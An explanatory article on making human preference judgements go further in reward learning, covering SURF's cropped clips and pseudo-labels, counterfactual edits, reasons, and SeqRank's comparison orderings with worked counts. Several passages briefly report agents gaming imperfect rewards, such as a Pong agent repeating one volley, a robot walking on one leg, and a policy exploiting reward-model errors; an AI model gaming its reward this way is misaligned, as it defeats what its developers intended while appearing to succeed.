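# Data augmentation and sequential pairwise comparison in learning from human preferences

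## What does a model learn from one human comparison?

Learning from human preferences trains a machine-learning system on people's choices between two of its outputs. It suits goals that people can recognise more easily than they can write down, such as a natural-looking walk or a good summary. Roboticists usually call it preference-based reinforcement learning; for language models it is commonly called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error, in which a system (the agent) adjusts its rule for acting (the policy) to collect more of a numerical reward. Every human choice takes somebody's time, so researchers have looked for ways to get more training out of each one. Data augmentation makes extra training examples from the choices already collected. Sequential pairwise comparison orders the questions so that the answers about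 some pairs determine the answers about others.

The method took its modern form in 2017. Until then, engineers mostly wrote the reward by hand as a formula over things like position and speed, but nobody knows how to write such a formula for scrambling an egg. A person can't supply all the rewards directly either, because the agent may need thousands of hours of practice, too much for anyone to watch. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) had people compare samples covering less than 1% of the agent's behaviour, and trained a neural network, the reward model, on their choices to score all of it.

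### The training loop

Their system has three parts that run at the same time. In the first, the agent acts in a simulated world, and a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts its policy to earn more of the reward that the reward model currently predicts. In the second, a program extracts short clips from the recorded behaviour and shows two of them to a person. Each clip, or segment, is a run of states and actions lasting one to two seconds. The person picks the better one, calls them equal, or declines to compare them, in which case the system discards the pair. Such an answer is called a judgement, and two segments with a label for the better one form a training pair. The third part fits the reward model to all the judgements so far. This changes the agent's rewards and therefore its behaviour, so the next clips show the person something new.

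People have to keep judging the agent's behaviour throughout training. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the judgements at the start, the reward model captured only part of the goal, and the agent maximised that part. In the video game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and it repeated the same volley over and over.

Language models go through much the same steps, with written answers in place of clips. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe the usual pipeline in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on good answers written by people. People then compare pairs of model-written answers to the same prompt. In one pair from PRISM, a dataset of such comparisons, the question is who the South African president is. One model answered Jacob Zuma, but the person preferred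 another model's answer, which named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The reward model is often a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single score. Finally, reinforcement learning trains the policy to maximize this score minus a penalty for drifting away from the fine-tuned model. Without the penalty, the policy could drift far enough to raise its score by exploiting the reward model's errors.

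### From a choice to a score

A person's choice has two possible values, while the agent needs a number. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. If the reward model gives items A and B the scores a and b, then

P(A preferred to B) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)) = 1 / (1 + exp(b − a))

Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. The chance that the person prefers A is then exp(2) / (exp(2) + exp(1)), which is 7.39 / 10.11, or 73%. The odds are 2.72 to one, which is the exponential of the score difference. Elo ratings in chess convert a gap in points into a chance of winning in the same way. A text answer gets a single score, while a segment's score is the sum of the rewards that the model assigns to each of its steps.

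Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded judgements as probable as possible, which means minimising the cross-entropy loss, averaged over the training pairs:

loss = −[y · log P(A preferred to B) + (1 − y) · log P(B preferred to A)]

Here y is 1 if the person chose A, 0 if they chose B, and 0.5 for a tie. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the loss is 0.31 when the person chooses A and 1.31 when they choose B. A training step pushes the chosen item's score up and the other's down. The strength of the push equals the probability the model gave to the opposite answer, so it is 0.27 if the person chose A and 0.73 if they chose B. An answer to which the model gave a high probability therefore changes the model little. A tie pulls the two scores towards each other.

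One judgement slightly changes the difference between two scores and leaves much undetermined. Liu and colleagues point out that comparisons can determine only differences between scores, not their absolute level, so scores of 102 and 101 would predict the same 73%. The label is also the same whether the person strongly preferred A or barely did. And because a segment's score is a sum, the loss pushes up the reward of every step in the preferred clip equally. If a robot walked well for a second and then stumbled, the model needs other comparisons to determine which part the person liked.

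The same network scores every segment, so an update from one comparison also changes the scores of segments that nobody has compared. The method depends on this because human judgements are scarce. In the driving game Enduro, Christiano and colleagues trained an agent to keep level with other cars using about 1,300 judgements for 4 million frames of play.

People also make mistakes, however far apart the two scores are. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming a person answers at random 10% of the time. That lowers the 73% to 71% and, more usefully, keeps every predicted probability between 5% and 95%, so one careless click cannot produce an enormous loss.

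### The price of a judgement

Contractors in the 2017 experiments took three to five seconds to make a typical judgement. With 700 judgements per task, the agents nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on a set of simulated robot tasks. Atari games took 5,500 judgements, and the results were less consistent. Each experiment required between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 judgements cost about $36 in labour at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for computing, and concluded that reducing the number of judgements further was already bringing diminishing returns.

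That conclusion now holds up poorly for language models. Judging a long technical answer takes much longer than the seconds needed to judge a clip of a robot, and may need an expert. In the 2026 online text of the handbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Nathan Lambert puts the cost of getting the most out of human data at hundreds of thousands of dollars, or millions. *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* estimates, from spending up to 2024, that data labelling costs about 3.1 times as much as the marginal compute. That figure covers every kind of human data, so it is little guide to the share spent on preferences. The sums are smaller in robotics, but Luu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, still describe a good reward model as needing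 hundreds to thousands of comparisons, and call the burden unsustainable.

One early approach was to improve the reinforcement learning around the human judgements. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) introduced an algorithm that does this, and many later robot methods build on it. An untrained agent moves at random, and a person can hardly say which random movement is better. PEBBLE therefore starts with unsupervised pre-training, which rewards the agent for reaching states unlike those it has already visited, so that the first clips people judge show varied and coherent behaviour. The agent also keeps all its past experience and learns from it repeatedly. The stored rewards become outdated whenever the reward model changes, so PEBBLE relabels all the stored experience with the new model each time.

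On three simulated walking and running tasks, PEBBLE used 1,400 judgements to match an agent trained on the true reward. Lee and colleagues also acted as judges themselves and taught a one-legged robot to backflip with 50 judgements. Christiano and colleagues had used 900 to teach the same kind of robot to backflip, but the comparison is loose because the trainers and the algorithm were different. In another test, a two-legged robot trained on the benchmark's hand-written reward got top scores by walking on one leg, but after 200 human judgements it walked on both.

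### Programs in place of people

A program made the 1,400 judgements on the walking and running tasks. This scripted judge adds up the true reward, which the agent never sees, over each segment and prefers the segment with the larger sum. Most studies of preference-based reinforcement learning use a scripted judge, as Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) observe in *PrefCLM*.

In *B-Pref*, a benchmark for these methods, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) explain that testing with real people is too slow, and that a known reward lets researchers measure exactly how well the trained agent does. Results in this field vary a lot from run to run, so researchers often repeat each experiment ten times. At four seconds a judgement, testing one method on one task with ten runs of 1,400 judgements each would take a person more than 15 hours.

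A scripted judge needs a reward formula, but people are asked for comparisons because no such formula is available. Scripted judges are therefore useful for testing and can't replace people in real use. People can also tire, misread a clip or contradict themselves, which a perfect scripted judge doesn't reproduce. B-Pref therefore includes scripted judges with deliberate faults: one gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, and another gives more weight to the end of a clip than to its beginning.

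A test with scripted judgements is good evidence that a method can make use of correct answers, but weaker evidence that it will still outperform other methods when people answer. In the robot tasks of Christiano and colleagues, human judgements ranged from half as useful as scripted ones to equally useful, except on one task where they were clearly better, apparently because the instructions told people to favour a robot that stood upright. On Atari, training on human answers often worked about as well as training on 40% fewer scripted ones. In *MENTOR* (2024), a study of robot and maze tasks, human and scripted labels disagreed on 10% to 20% of comparisons, yet improved training by similar amounts. However, *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites evidence that the relative performance of algorithms can differ between human and simulated judgements.

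### Two ways to economise, and two ways to measure it

When human judgements are limited to a few hundred, one option is to make more training pairs from the same judgements. In an asked pair, the label is a person's judgement of that pair. The model in training can also guess a label, which is then called a pseudo-label. *SURF* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2022) combines pseudo-labels with cropped clips. Or a program can deduce a label from judgements on other pairs, which makes an inferred pair. If a person prefers A to B and B to C, it is reasonable to add that A beats C, an assumption called transitivity.

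The other way is to collect more useful judgements by avoiding questions whose answers the model can already predict, because an unexpected answer changes its scores more. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models and asked people to compare the pairs on which the models' predictions differed most.

*ResponseRank* (2025) describes two methods, SeqRank and LiRE, as combining a strategy for asking questions with data augmentation, and notes that they need control over which questions the person gets. This limits their use in practice, because the questions in an existing dataset can't be reordered, although its clips can still be cropped.

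Papers on both approaches claim "feedback efficiency", a term with two meanings. The SeqRank paper, *Sequential Preference Ranking for Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2023), defines it as the number of training pairs divided by the number of judgements. This measure is better called pairs per judgement, and ordinary comparison scores 1 on it. The LiRE paper, *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024), uses the term for a similar count and reports 11.33.

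In B-Pref, by contrast, feedback efficiency means how well the trained agent performs, relative to one trained on the true reward, at various budgets of judgements. Park and colleagues also use the term in this sense. A method's judgement saving is how many fewer judgements it needs than the standard method to reach the same final performance. If the standard method needs 1,000 judgements to succeed at a task 80% of the time and a new one needs 400, the saving is 600. Measuring the saving requires results at more than one budget, because a test at a single budget can only show that the new method scores higher for the same human effort.

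Pairs per judgement can rise without reducing the number of judgements needed. Suppose 100 judgements give 100 training pairs, and we include each pair ten times. The set now has 1,000 pairs, and pairs per judgement has risen from 1 to 10, nearly LiRE's figure. But each original pair makes up the same share of the set as before, so the average loss is unchanged for every possible setting of the reward model, and the same setting minimises it. The copies therefore save no judgements. Adding up the losses instead of averaging them would multiply the total by ten, which has the same effect as taking bigger training steps. Cropped clips and inferred pairs are not plain copies and may well help, but we can't tell how much by counting them. To find out, somebody has to train the agent on different numbers of judgements and see how it performs.

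## Can cropped clips and guessed labels stand in for human judgements?

SURF adds two sources of training pairs to the PEBBLE algorithm, neither of which takes any human time. It crops clips that a judge has already compared, and it uses the reward model's own guesses as labels for pairs that nobody has compared. Park and colleagues tested SURF by training agents on different numbers of judgements. When the judge makes no mistakes, SURF usually beats PEBBLE on the same number of judgements, though the gain varies a lot between tasks. SURF has done worse than PEBBLE when the judge makes mistakes.

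### Cropping a clip

A person who prefers one clip of a walking robot to another would probably still prefer it if both clips started a moment later. SURF relies on this. Each time a judged pair comes up in training, a program makes a shortened copy of it:

1. It draws one length for both segments. The originals are 60 steps long, and the copies are 45 to 55.
2. It draws a starting point for each segment separately, from all those that leave room for the chosen length.
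3. It cuts out the two windows and gives the new pair the label of the old one.

The windows need the same length because a segment's score is a sum over its steps. If every step earned about 0.5, a window with 10 extra steps would score 5 points more, and the Bradley-Terry model would give it a 99% chance of winning. Because the windows have separate starting points, their relative timing varies, and the reward model has to reproduce the judgement regardless. If it had fitted a judgement by giving a huge reward to one odd posture at the start of the preferred clip, it would make wrong predictions for windows that leave out this posture, and training would shift the reward to other steps.

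One judgement can give 1,441 different pairs in this way, but any two windows from the same segment share at least 30 steps, and the judge contributed only the original label. Cropping adds the assumption that small shifts in timing don't change which clip is better. Where that assumption holds, the model can learn it without further judgements.

### Labels from the model itself

An agent's stored experience holds far more clips than anyone will ever judge. SURF draws pairs from it at random: 100 for every judged pair when the whole budget is under 1,000 judgements, and 10 otherwise. The reward model predicts the better clip in each pair, and this prediction serves as the pseudo-label. Training then minimises

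loss = L(judged pair, judgement) + λ · C · L(unjudged pair, pseudo-label)

L is the cross-entropy loss. C is 1 if the model gives the pseudo-label a probability above a threshold τ, and 0 otherwise. The weight λ sets how much the pseudo-labels count. Park and colleagues set λ to 1, and τ to 0.999 for three of their tasks and 0.99 for the others. Each training batch contains four unjudged pairs for every judged one, because many unjudged pairs don't pass the threshold and so don't count towards the loss. SURF also crops the unjudged pairs after labelling them.

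Without the threshold, the model would also train on guesses little better than chance. Even if the model's probabilities are accurate, a guess with a probability of 60% is wrong 40% of the time. *RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) cites B-Pref's finding that an error rate of only 10% can dramatically lower performance.

Because the clips are long, a small difference in reward per step is enough to reach the 0.99 threshold. The clips' total scores must differ by 4.6, which over 60 steps averages less than 0.08 per step, and the reward for each step can range from −1 to 1.

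A pair that passes the threshold teaches the model little by itself. Its push on the scores equals the probability the model gives to the opposite answer, which is at most 0.01 at this threshold. These pushes probably matter because there are many of them, and because the model soon fits a hundred real judgements almost perfectly, after which those judgements hardly push the scores. Cropping can also strengthen a push, since the model guesses the label from the full clips and then has to predict it from shorter ones. Park and colleagues describe the overall effect as forcing the model towards definite predictions on clips without judgements.

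### What SURF saved in its own tests

A scripted judge answered all the comparisons, and Park and colleagues ran each experiment five times. Six of the nine tasks came from Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, and three came from the DeepMind Control Suite, where simulated bodies walk and run. SURF beat PEBBLE on all nine with the same number of judgements. On four of the arm tasks, SURF matched an agent trained on the true reward.

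Window Open, in which the arm has to open a window, gave the most striking result. With 400 judgements, SURF succeeded nearly every time and PEBBLE about half the time. In the earlier PEBBLE paper, PEBBLE did as well as the agent with the true reward after 2,500 judgements, but it might have managed with fewer. We only know that it needs more than 400 and no more than 2,500, so SURF saved at most 2,100 judgements.

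Most of the detailed tests used Walker-walk, in which a two-legged body learns to walk. SURF beat PEBBLE with 50, 100, 200 and 400 judgements, and the gap was widest at 50 and 100. With 100 judgements, pseudo-labels and cropping each improved on PEBBLE, and combining them worked best. The combination also worked best on Window Open with 400 judgements and on Hammer, another arm task, with 10,000. Of the settings tested, the weight λ mattered most. The threshold made little difference on Walker-walk between 0.97 and 0.999, but 0.95 was worse. Using seven unjudged pairs per judged pair was slightly worse than using four, perhaps because the model was overfitting to its own pseudo-labels.

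Cropping also did better than two ways of altering the numbers that describe the robot's state. Random amplitude scaling multiplies all the states in a clip by one random factor between 0.8 and 1.2. This improved on PEBBLE, but by less than cropping. Adding Gaussian noise gave worse results than no augmentation. A cropped clip still consists of states the robot was in, whereas noise can produce states it could never reach. Combining cropping with scaling or noise brought no gain over cropping alone.

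Finally, Park and colleagues replaced the state numbers with 84-by-84-pixel camera images. SURF again beat PEBBLE on the three walking and running tasks, and on Walker-walk it matched training on the true reward with 200 judgements. However, two of these tasks used gentler settings, with crops that kept 48 to 52 of the 54 steps and a λ of 0.1, so a guessed label counted a tenth as much as a real one.

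### When a crop makes the label false

Suppose a robot arm fumbles for the first 45 steps of segment A, earning nothing, then acts correctly and earns 1 in each of the last 5 steps. In segment B, it does something mildly useful throughout and earns 0.08 in each of its 50 steps. The total reward is 5 for A and 4 for B, so a judge who goes by the true reward prefers A.

If both clips are cropped to 45 steps, B earns 3.6 wherever its window starts. A's window has six possible starting points, which give it 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 of the good steps. A beats B only when its window contains 4 or 5 of them. In the other four cases the label is false, and in one of those the model learns to prefer 45 steps of fumbling to steady useful work.

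Cropping is riskiest when a clip's value depends on a brief event near its edge, such as a grasp or a fall. Walker-walk rewards every step of good walking, so almost any window of a good clip is good too. This may be why cropping improved PEBBLE there even when the crop length varied by 20 steps in either direction, and why 20 was only slightly worse than 10. I would not expect such large variation to work as well on a task that depends on a single moment.

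Changing the states themselves can also make a label false. Kang, He and colleagues (2023) call this the similarity trap in *STRAPPER*. People prefer a car that drives straight to one that drives crookedly. But if one step of the straight drive is changed so that the car fails to avoid a pedestrian, they prefer the crooked one. The two straight drives are nearly identical but need opposite labels when compared with the crooked drive, so it is a mistake to train the model to treat them alike.

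Kang and colleagues added four methods for using unjudged clips to PEBBLE. One was SURF's pseudo-labelling, and the others also trained the model to give the same answer when the states changed by at most half a percent. All four improved on PEBBLE in two walking tasks, but the methods that relied on small changes did poorly in two arm tasks. This may be because pressing a button takes more precision than walking, so small changes matter more. Kang and colleagues then added a penalty on uncertain predictions, which helped on arm tasks but hurt on walking tasks. These results are weaker evidence than Park and colleagues' because they come from three runs per task rather than five.

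### How guesses entrench mistakes

A pseudo-label contains no information from the judge beyond what the model has already learned, correctly or not. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how a model can learn the wrong thing. Someone wants a robot arm to pick up a box large enough for toys. Every comparison shows a large red box and a small blue one, and the person always prefers the large one. A reward model can fit all these judgements by rewarding the colour red.

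Suppose SURF now draws an unjudged pair in which the arm picks up a small red box in one clip and a large blue box in the other. The model may give the red box clip a 99.99% probability of being preferred. That guess passes the threshold and becomes a training label, which raises the reward for red a little more. The agent then practises picking up red boxes, and its new clips supply more pairs for the model to label the same way.

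The threshold excludes pairs on which the model has no clear prediction, but it can't exclude this one. The probability measures how far apart the model's scores are, and a model trained on a few dozen judgements can put them far apart for a bad reason. Raising the threshold from 0.99 to 0.999 would make no difference here. Cheng and colleagues note that errors from wrong selections usually accumulate when a model selects its own training examples.

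A new judgement on such a pair would strongly correct the model, but SURF selects pairs on which its three reward models disagree. If all three have learned to reward red, the judge is unlikely to see the pair.

Near-identical clips have such close scores that guessed labels for them rarely pass the threshold, so SURF learns mostly from pairs that are already easy for it. Kang and colleagues argue that without a threshold, an undertrained model would label near-identical clips as ties, and the next model would learn to overlook the one step that mattered.

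### How SURF has done in other researchers' tests

Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) report the most useful independent test in *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards*. They ran PEBBLE, SURF and their own method, REED, ten times each with a scripted judge that made no errors. The table gives each agent's reward, averaged over training, as a share of the reward earned by an agent trained on the true reward. The REED column shows the better of its two versions.

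| Task | Judgements | PEBBLE | SURF | REED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker-walk | 50 | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.62 |
| Walker-walk | 500 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| Quadruped-walk | 50 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| Quadruped-walk | 500 | 0.56 | 0.80 | 1.10 |
| Cheetah-run | 50 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Cheetah-run | 500 | 0.86 | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| Button Press | 2,500 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| Button Press | 10,000 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
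| Sweep Into | 2,500 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Sweep Into | 10,000 | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Mean | | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

SURF beat PEBBLE in nine of the ten comparisons, but some of the gains were much smaller than the standard deviation between runs, which was roughly 0.1 to 0.3. On Walker-walk, the benefit was large with 50 judgements and nearly gone with 500. On Cheetah-run, SURF barely improved with ten times as many judgements and ended far below PEBBLE. This could be because some cropped clips no longer matched their human judgements, or because training reinforced wrong guessed labels, but we can't tell which from this experiment.

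In the table, SURF with the smaller budget never matched PEBBLE with the larger one, although it came close on Sweep Into. On the walking and running tasks, SURF did not make up for having 450 fewer judgements out of 500. These results are averages over training, not final results, so they don't contradict the Window Open figure, but they suggest that a sixfold saving is a favourable case. *Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences* (2024), which also used error-free judgements, reports that a method that estimates which steps in a clip matter most improved on PEBBLE by more than SURF did.

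REED uses unjudged experience without guessing anybody's preference. It trains part of the reward model to predict the next state from the current state and action. The next state is a recorded fact, so this can't entrench a mistaken preference as a pseudo-label can. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (Yang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) takes the idea further for fixed datasets. Its method first learns from unjudged recordings how the simulated world behaves, then uses judgements to find the behaviour people want. On tasks with a four-legged body, cutting the judgements from 2,000 to 200 lowered performance by only about 10%.

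SURF does much worse when the judge makes mistakes. Cheng and colleagues reversed some of a scripted judge's answers, at five error rates of up to 30%, and ran each method ten times. Averaged over the error rates, SURF did worse than PEBBLE on all six tasks. On Walker-walk it scored 211 points against PEBBLE's 692, and on Hammer it succeeded 11% of the time against 26%. A wrong answer does more harm in SURF because every crop of the pair gets the same wrong label, and the model's guesses about other pairs may reflect the mistake too.

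More recent papers tend to cite SURF without testing it, so there is little direct evidence of how it compares with the newest methods. *SENIOR* (Ni, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes SURF but compares its own method with five others, and Yang and colleagues also leave SURF out of their tests.

### Edits that are meant to change the answer

Cropping must leave the preference unchanged. Another approach is to edit a clip to make it worse, then label the original as better. *Robometer* (2026) does this by playing part of a recording of a robot succeeding at a task backwards, so that the robot appears to undo its progress. This requires a successful recording, but no human judgement of the new pair.

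Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *PRIMT*, used a language model for the editing. When one trajectory (a longer record of states and actions) clearly beats another, the language model looks for the steps that made it better. It then alters one of them, for instance by making the gripper close slightly late, and smooths two or three steps on either side. The result is a counterfactual trajectory, a version of what happened with one thing changed. A program discards edits that are too large, and the language model checks that the edited version is worse before the pair is used for training.

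Such a pair can show the reward model which step mattered, which an ordinary judgement can't. The two trajectories share most of their steps, and the rewards for shared steps cancel when the model compares the sums. The push therefore falls only on the steps that differ. PRIMT adds an extra loss with two parts. At each edited step, the first part is

log(1 + exp(reward of edited step − reward of original step))

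This is small when the original step has the higher reward. It requires every edited step to score lower, whereas the ordinary loss requires only a lower total. The second part penalises differences in reward at all other steps. Identical states get identical rewards, so this penalty can matter only where the smoothing changed the state.

Wang and colleagues tested PRIMT on two walking or standing tasks and six arm tasks, with five runs each. It beat the other methods that took their labels from language or vision models. It was competitive with training on a scripted judge's labels and did better on two tasks. They also tested removing parts of the system on two tasks. Final performance fell significantly when they left out the counterfactual trajectories, and also when they kept the trajectories but dropped the extra loss.

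These tests don't measure how many human judgements the edits could save, because PRIMT uses none. Language and vision models supplied all the labels, so its results depend on how well those models label robot behaviour. The edited trajectories also aren't fully realistic. If a gripper closes late, it may miss the block, and the later steps should change, but PRIMT leaves them as they were. The edited trajectory might then show a block rising into the air after a failed grasp.

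### Asking for a reason

Cropping clips and guessing labels add no new information from the judge. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues instead ask the judge for a short reason with each choice, such as "because it picks up the large box". A choice between two clips carries at most one bit of information, and in this example only the reason shows that the judge cared about the box's size rather than its colour.

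Their method, ReCouPLe, represents each trajectory as a vector, a list of numbers that the reward model learns to produce. A language model with fixed weights turns the task description and the reason into vectors with the same number of entries. ReCouPLe splits the trajectory's vector into a part parallel to the reason's vector and a part at right angles to it, and computes a reward from each.

In a simple example, each trajectory is a vector of two numbers, the first for the size of the box and the second for its colour. Trajectory A is (3, 4) and B is (1, 6). If the task gives both numbers a weight of 1, each trajectory earns 7, so an ordinary reward model predicts a tie. But the judge prefers A because of the box's size. The part of the reward that comes from size is 3 for A and 1 for B, which gives A an 88% chance of winning on size alone. ReCouPLe trains this part to predict the judgement.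 Its stricter version also pulls the remaining parts, 4 and 6, towards each other, so that colour can't explain the choice. A looser version, which suits tasks where people have many different reasons, requires only that the stated reason account for more of the difference than everything else does.

The first test reproduced the box problem in simulation. Size and colour always went together in training, and the researchers then swapped the colours. The second test used three Meta-World tasks for training and a new one for testing, to see whether a reason learned on one task would carry over to another. At best, ReCouPLe predicted preferences 1.5 times as accurately as the baselines when conditions changed, and agents trained on its rewards did twice as well on new tasks. The comparisons were synthetic.

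A reason also takes human time, unlike a crop or a pseudo-label. Christiano and colleagues' contractors needed three to five seconds for a click, and typing a sentence takes longer, so two plain judgements might take less time than one judgement with a reason. A fair comparison would give both methods the same number of minutes of human work rather than the same number of judgements.

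## How does comparing in sequence produce extra pairs?

If a judge compares segment A with B and then C with D, the answers don't show whether A is better than C. If the judge instead compares B with C after A with B, and prefers A to B and B to C, transitivity gives a third training pair, A over C. Hwang and colleagues designed SeqRank to order the questions so that this happens often. Unlike SURF's pseudo-labels, the extra labels follow from the judge's answers, so a badly trained reward model can't corrupt them.

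### Defenders and challengers

In SeqRank, the judge first compares two new segments. Every later comparison is between a segment the judge has already compared, called the defender, and a new one, called the challenger. The program draws the challenger at random from the agent's stored experience.

In sequential comparison, the defender is the segment sampled just before the challenger, whether it won or lost. The judge compares segments 1 and 2, then 2 and 3, then 3 and 4. In root comparison, the defender is the best segment found so far.

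Root comparison is named after the root of the tree in which the program stores the results. The root is the best segment so far. If a challenger loses to the root, the program places it directly below. If the challenger wins, it becomes the new root, and the old root moves down a level with everything beneath it. Each segment is better than all the segments on the branches below it, so the program can form a training pair from that segment and each one below it.

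Hwang and colleagues' formula for root comparison picks the defender with the highest score under the reward model, but their counts and their description of the tree follow the judge's choices, as does the discussion below. The two rules can pick different defenders while the reward model is still poor.

The program can write out all the questions for sequential comparison in advance, because they don't depend on the answers. In root comparison, it has to wait for each answer before it can choose the next question, so several judges can't work on the same tree at once.

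### Nine judgements on ten segments

Hwang and colleagues illustrate both methods with ten segments whose true rewards, in sampling order, are 2, 5, 1, 8, 6, 4, 3, 7, 9 and 10. The judge always prefers the segment with the higher reward. No two rewards are equal, so the table identifies each segment by its reward. It also shows how many training pairs each judgement adds, including the pair being judged.

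| Challenger | Defender (sequential) | Pairs added | Defender (root) | Pairs added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| 8 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| 6 | 8 | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| 4 | 6 | 2 | 8 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 8 | 1 |
| 7 | 3 | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| 9 | 7 | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| 10 | 9 | 3 | 9 | 9 |
| Total | | 15 | | 26 |

Sequential comparison adds its first inferred pair when 4 loses to 6. Since 6 has already lost to 8, the program can infer that 8 beats 4. When 3 then loses to 4, it must also be worse than 6 and 8, so this judgement adds three pairs, two of them inferred. The next challenger, 7, beats 3 and ends the streak. Both 7 and 4 are better than 3, but the program can't infer from this which of the two is better.

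The program can therefore infer a pair only if the rewards keep rising or keep falling from one segment to the other. Mathematicians call such a stretch a run. The five runs in the example are 2–5, 5–1, 1–8, 8–6–4–3 and 3–7–9–10, and neighbouring runs share a segment. A run of k segments contains k(k − 1)/2 pairs, so the total is 1 + 1 + 1 + 6 + 6 = 15.

In root comparison, 8 beats 5, which has already beaten 2 and 1, so this judgement adds three pairs. The next four challengers lose to 8, and each adds only the pair being compared. Then 9 beats 8 and, by inference, the seven segments below 8, which adds eight pairs. Finally, 10 beats 9 and, by inference, all the other segments.

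Ten segments make 45 possible pairs. Root comparison leaves 19 of them undecided, all among the seven worst segments. For example, it doesn't reveal whether 7 is better than 3, a pair the judge compares directly in sequential comparison. Sequential comparison leaves 30 undecided, including whether 10 is better than 8. With nine independent comparisons, the judge would see 18 different segments and the program would get nine training pairs.

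### Three assumptions

To work out how many pairs these methods give on average, Hwang and colleagues make three assumptions:

1. Uniform sampling: every segment in the agent's stored experience is equally likely to be drawn. All orderings of the sampled segments, from worst to best, are then equally likely.
2. Completeness: the judge always prefers one segment to the other, so there are no ties.
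3. Transitivity: the judge would agree with every inferred label.

The averages below hold only if segments are sampled uniformly, which the method itself doesn't require. If the program took segments from oldest to newest, an improving agent would tend to produce long rising runs, and both methods would infer more pairs than these averages. People's choices aren't always transitive, so some inferred labels may be wrong.

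### The average for root comparison

In a random order, each of the first n segments is equally likely to be the best of them, so the nth segment becomes the new root with probability 1/n. It then beats all n − 1 earlier segments and adds n − 1 pairs. Otherwise it adds one. The expected number of pairs it adds is

(1/n) · (n − 1) + (1 − 1/n) · 1 = 2 − 2/n

For the second segment this gives 1, which is right because the first judgement always makes exactly one pair. Adding up the gains for M segments gives

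average pairs = 2 · [M − (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/M)]

The sum in round brackets is the Mth harmonic number. It grows slowly, from 2.9 for 10 segments to 5.2 for 101. On average, nine judgements on 10 segments therefore give 14.1 pairs, or 1.57 per judgement. For 100 judgements on 101 segments, the average is 192 pairs, or 1.92 per judgement. Hwang and colleagues' figure of two pairs per judgement is the limit as the sequence gets longer.

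The same sum appears in a classic puzzle about an employer who interviews candidates in random order and hires each one who is better than all the previous ones. According to lecture notes from the University of San Francisco, the expected number of hires is the harmonic number. For 101 segments it is 5.2, which includes the first segment even though there is no earlier one to compare it with, so on average only about four of the 100 challengers win. All 92 inferred pairs come from those wins, since a challenger that loses adds only the pair that was compared.

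A win also adds more pairs the later it comes, so the total depends heavily on the order in which the segments happen to come. In the worked example, the two best segments came last and added 17 of the 26 pairs. Only about 2% of the orderings of ten segments would give root comparison 26 pairs or more, and just over half would give 13 or fewer.

### The average for sequential comparison

For sequential comparison, Hwang and colleagues report a long-run average of 1.392 pairs per judgement. They calculate the average for M segments, which they call a(M), from the averages for shorter sequences:

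a(M) = 2 − 2/M! + the sum, for j from 2 to M − 1, of a(M − j + 1) · 2j/(j + 1)!

The exclamation mark means a factorial, so 4! = 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24. The term 2 − 2/M! is the average number of pairs in the first run. The fraction 2j/(j + 1)! is the chance that the first run ends at segment j. The term a(M − j + 1) is meant to be the average number of pairs in the rest of the sequence. As M grows, each extra segment increases a(M) by 1/(e − 2), where e is about 2.718, which gives the 1.392.

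A direct count, which is not in the paper, gives a slightly higher figure. Any k segments in a row have k! possible orderings, and in two of these the rewards rise or fall all the way. The probability of an unbroken stretch is therefore 2/k!, which Godbole (2026), in *An Erdős Rényi Law for the Longest Consecutive Monotone Block*, also uses in a study of random orderings. Each unbroken stretch gives one training pair, made of its first and last segments. Since M segments contain M − k + 1 stretches of length k,

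average pairs = the sum, for k from 2 to M, of (M − k + 1) · 2/k!

For four segments, this is 3 + 2/3 + 1/12 = 3.75. The 3 is the number of pairs asked about, and the fractions add up to the average number of inferred pairs.

Four segments have only 24 orderings, so it is easy to check this figure. Canfield and Wilf (2008), in *Counting permutations by their alternating runs*, list how many orderings have each number of runs, and the pairs follow from the lengths of the runs:

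| Runs | Orderings | Pairs in each | Total pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 6 | 12 |
| 2 | 12 | 4 | 48 |
| 3 | 10 | 3 | 30 |
| All | 24 | | 90 |

Dividing 90 by 24 gives 3.75 again, but the formula in the SeqRank paper gives about 3.72. The formula's result can't be the exact average over 24 equally likely orderings, because the total would then be about 89.33 pairs, and the total must be a whole number.

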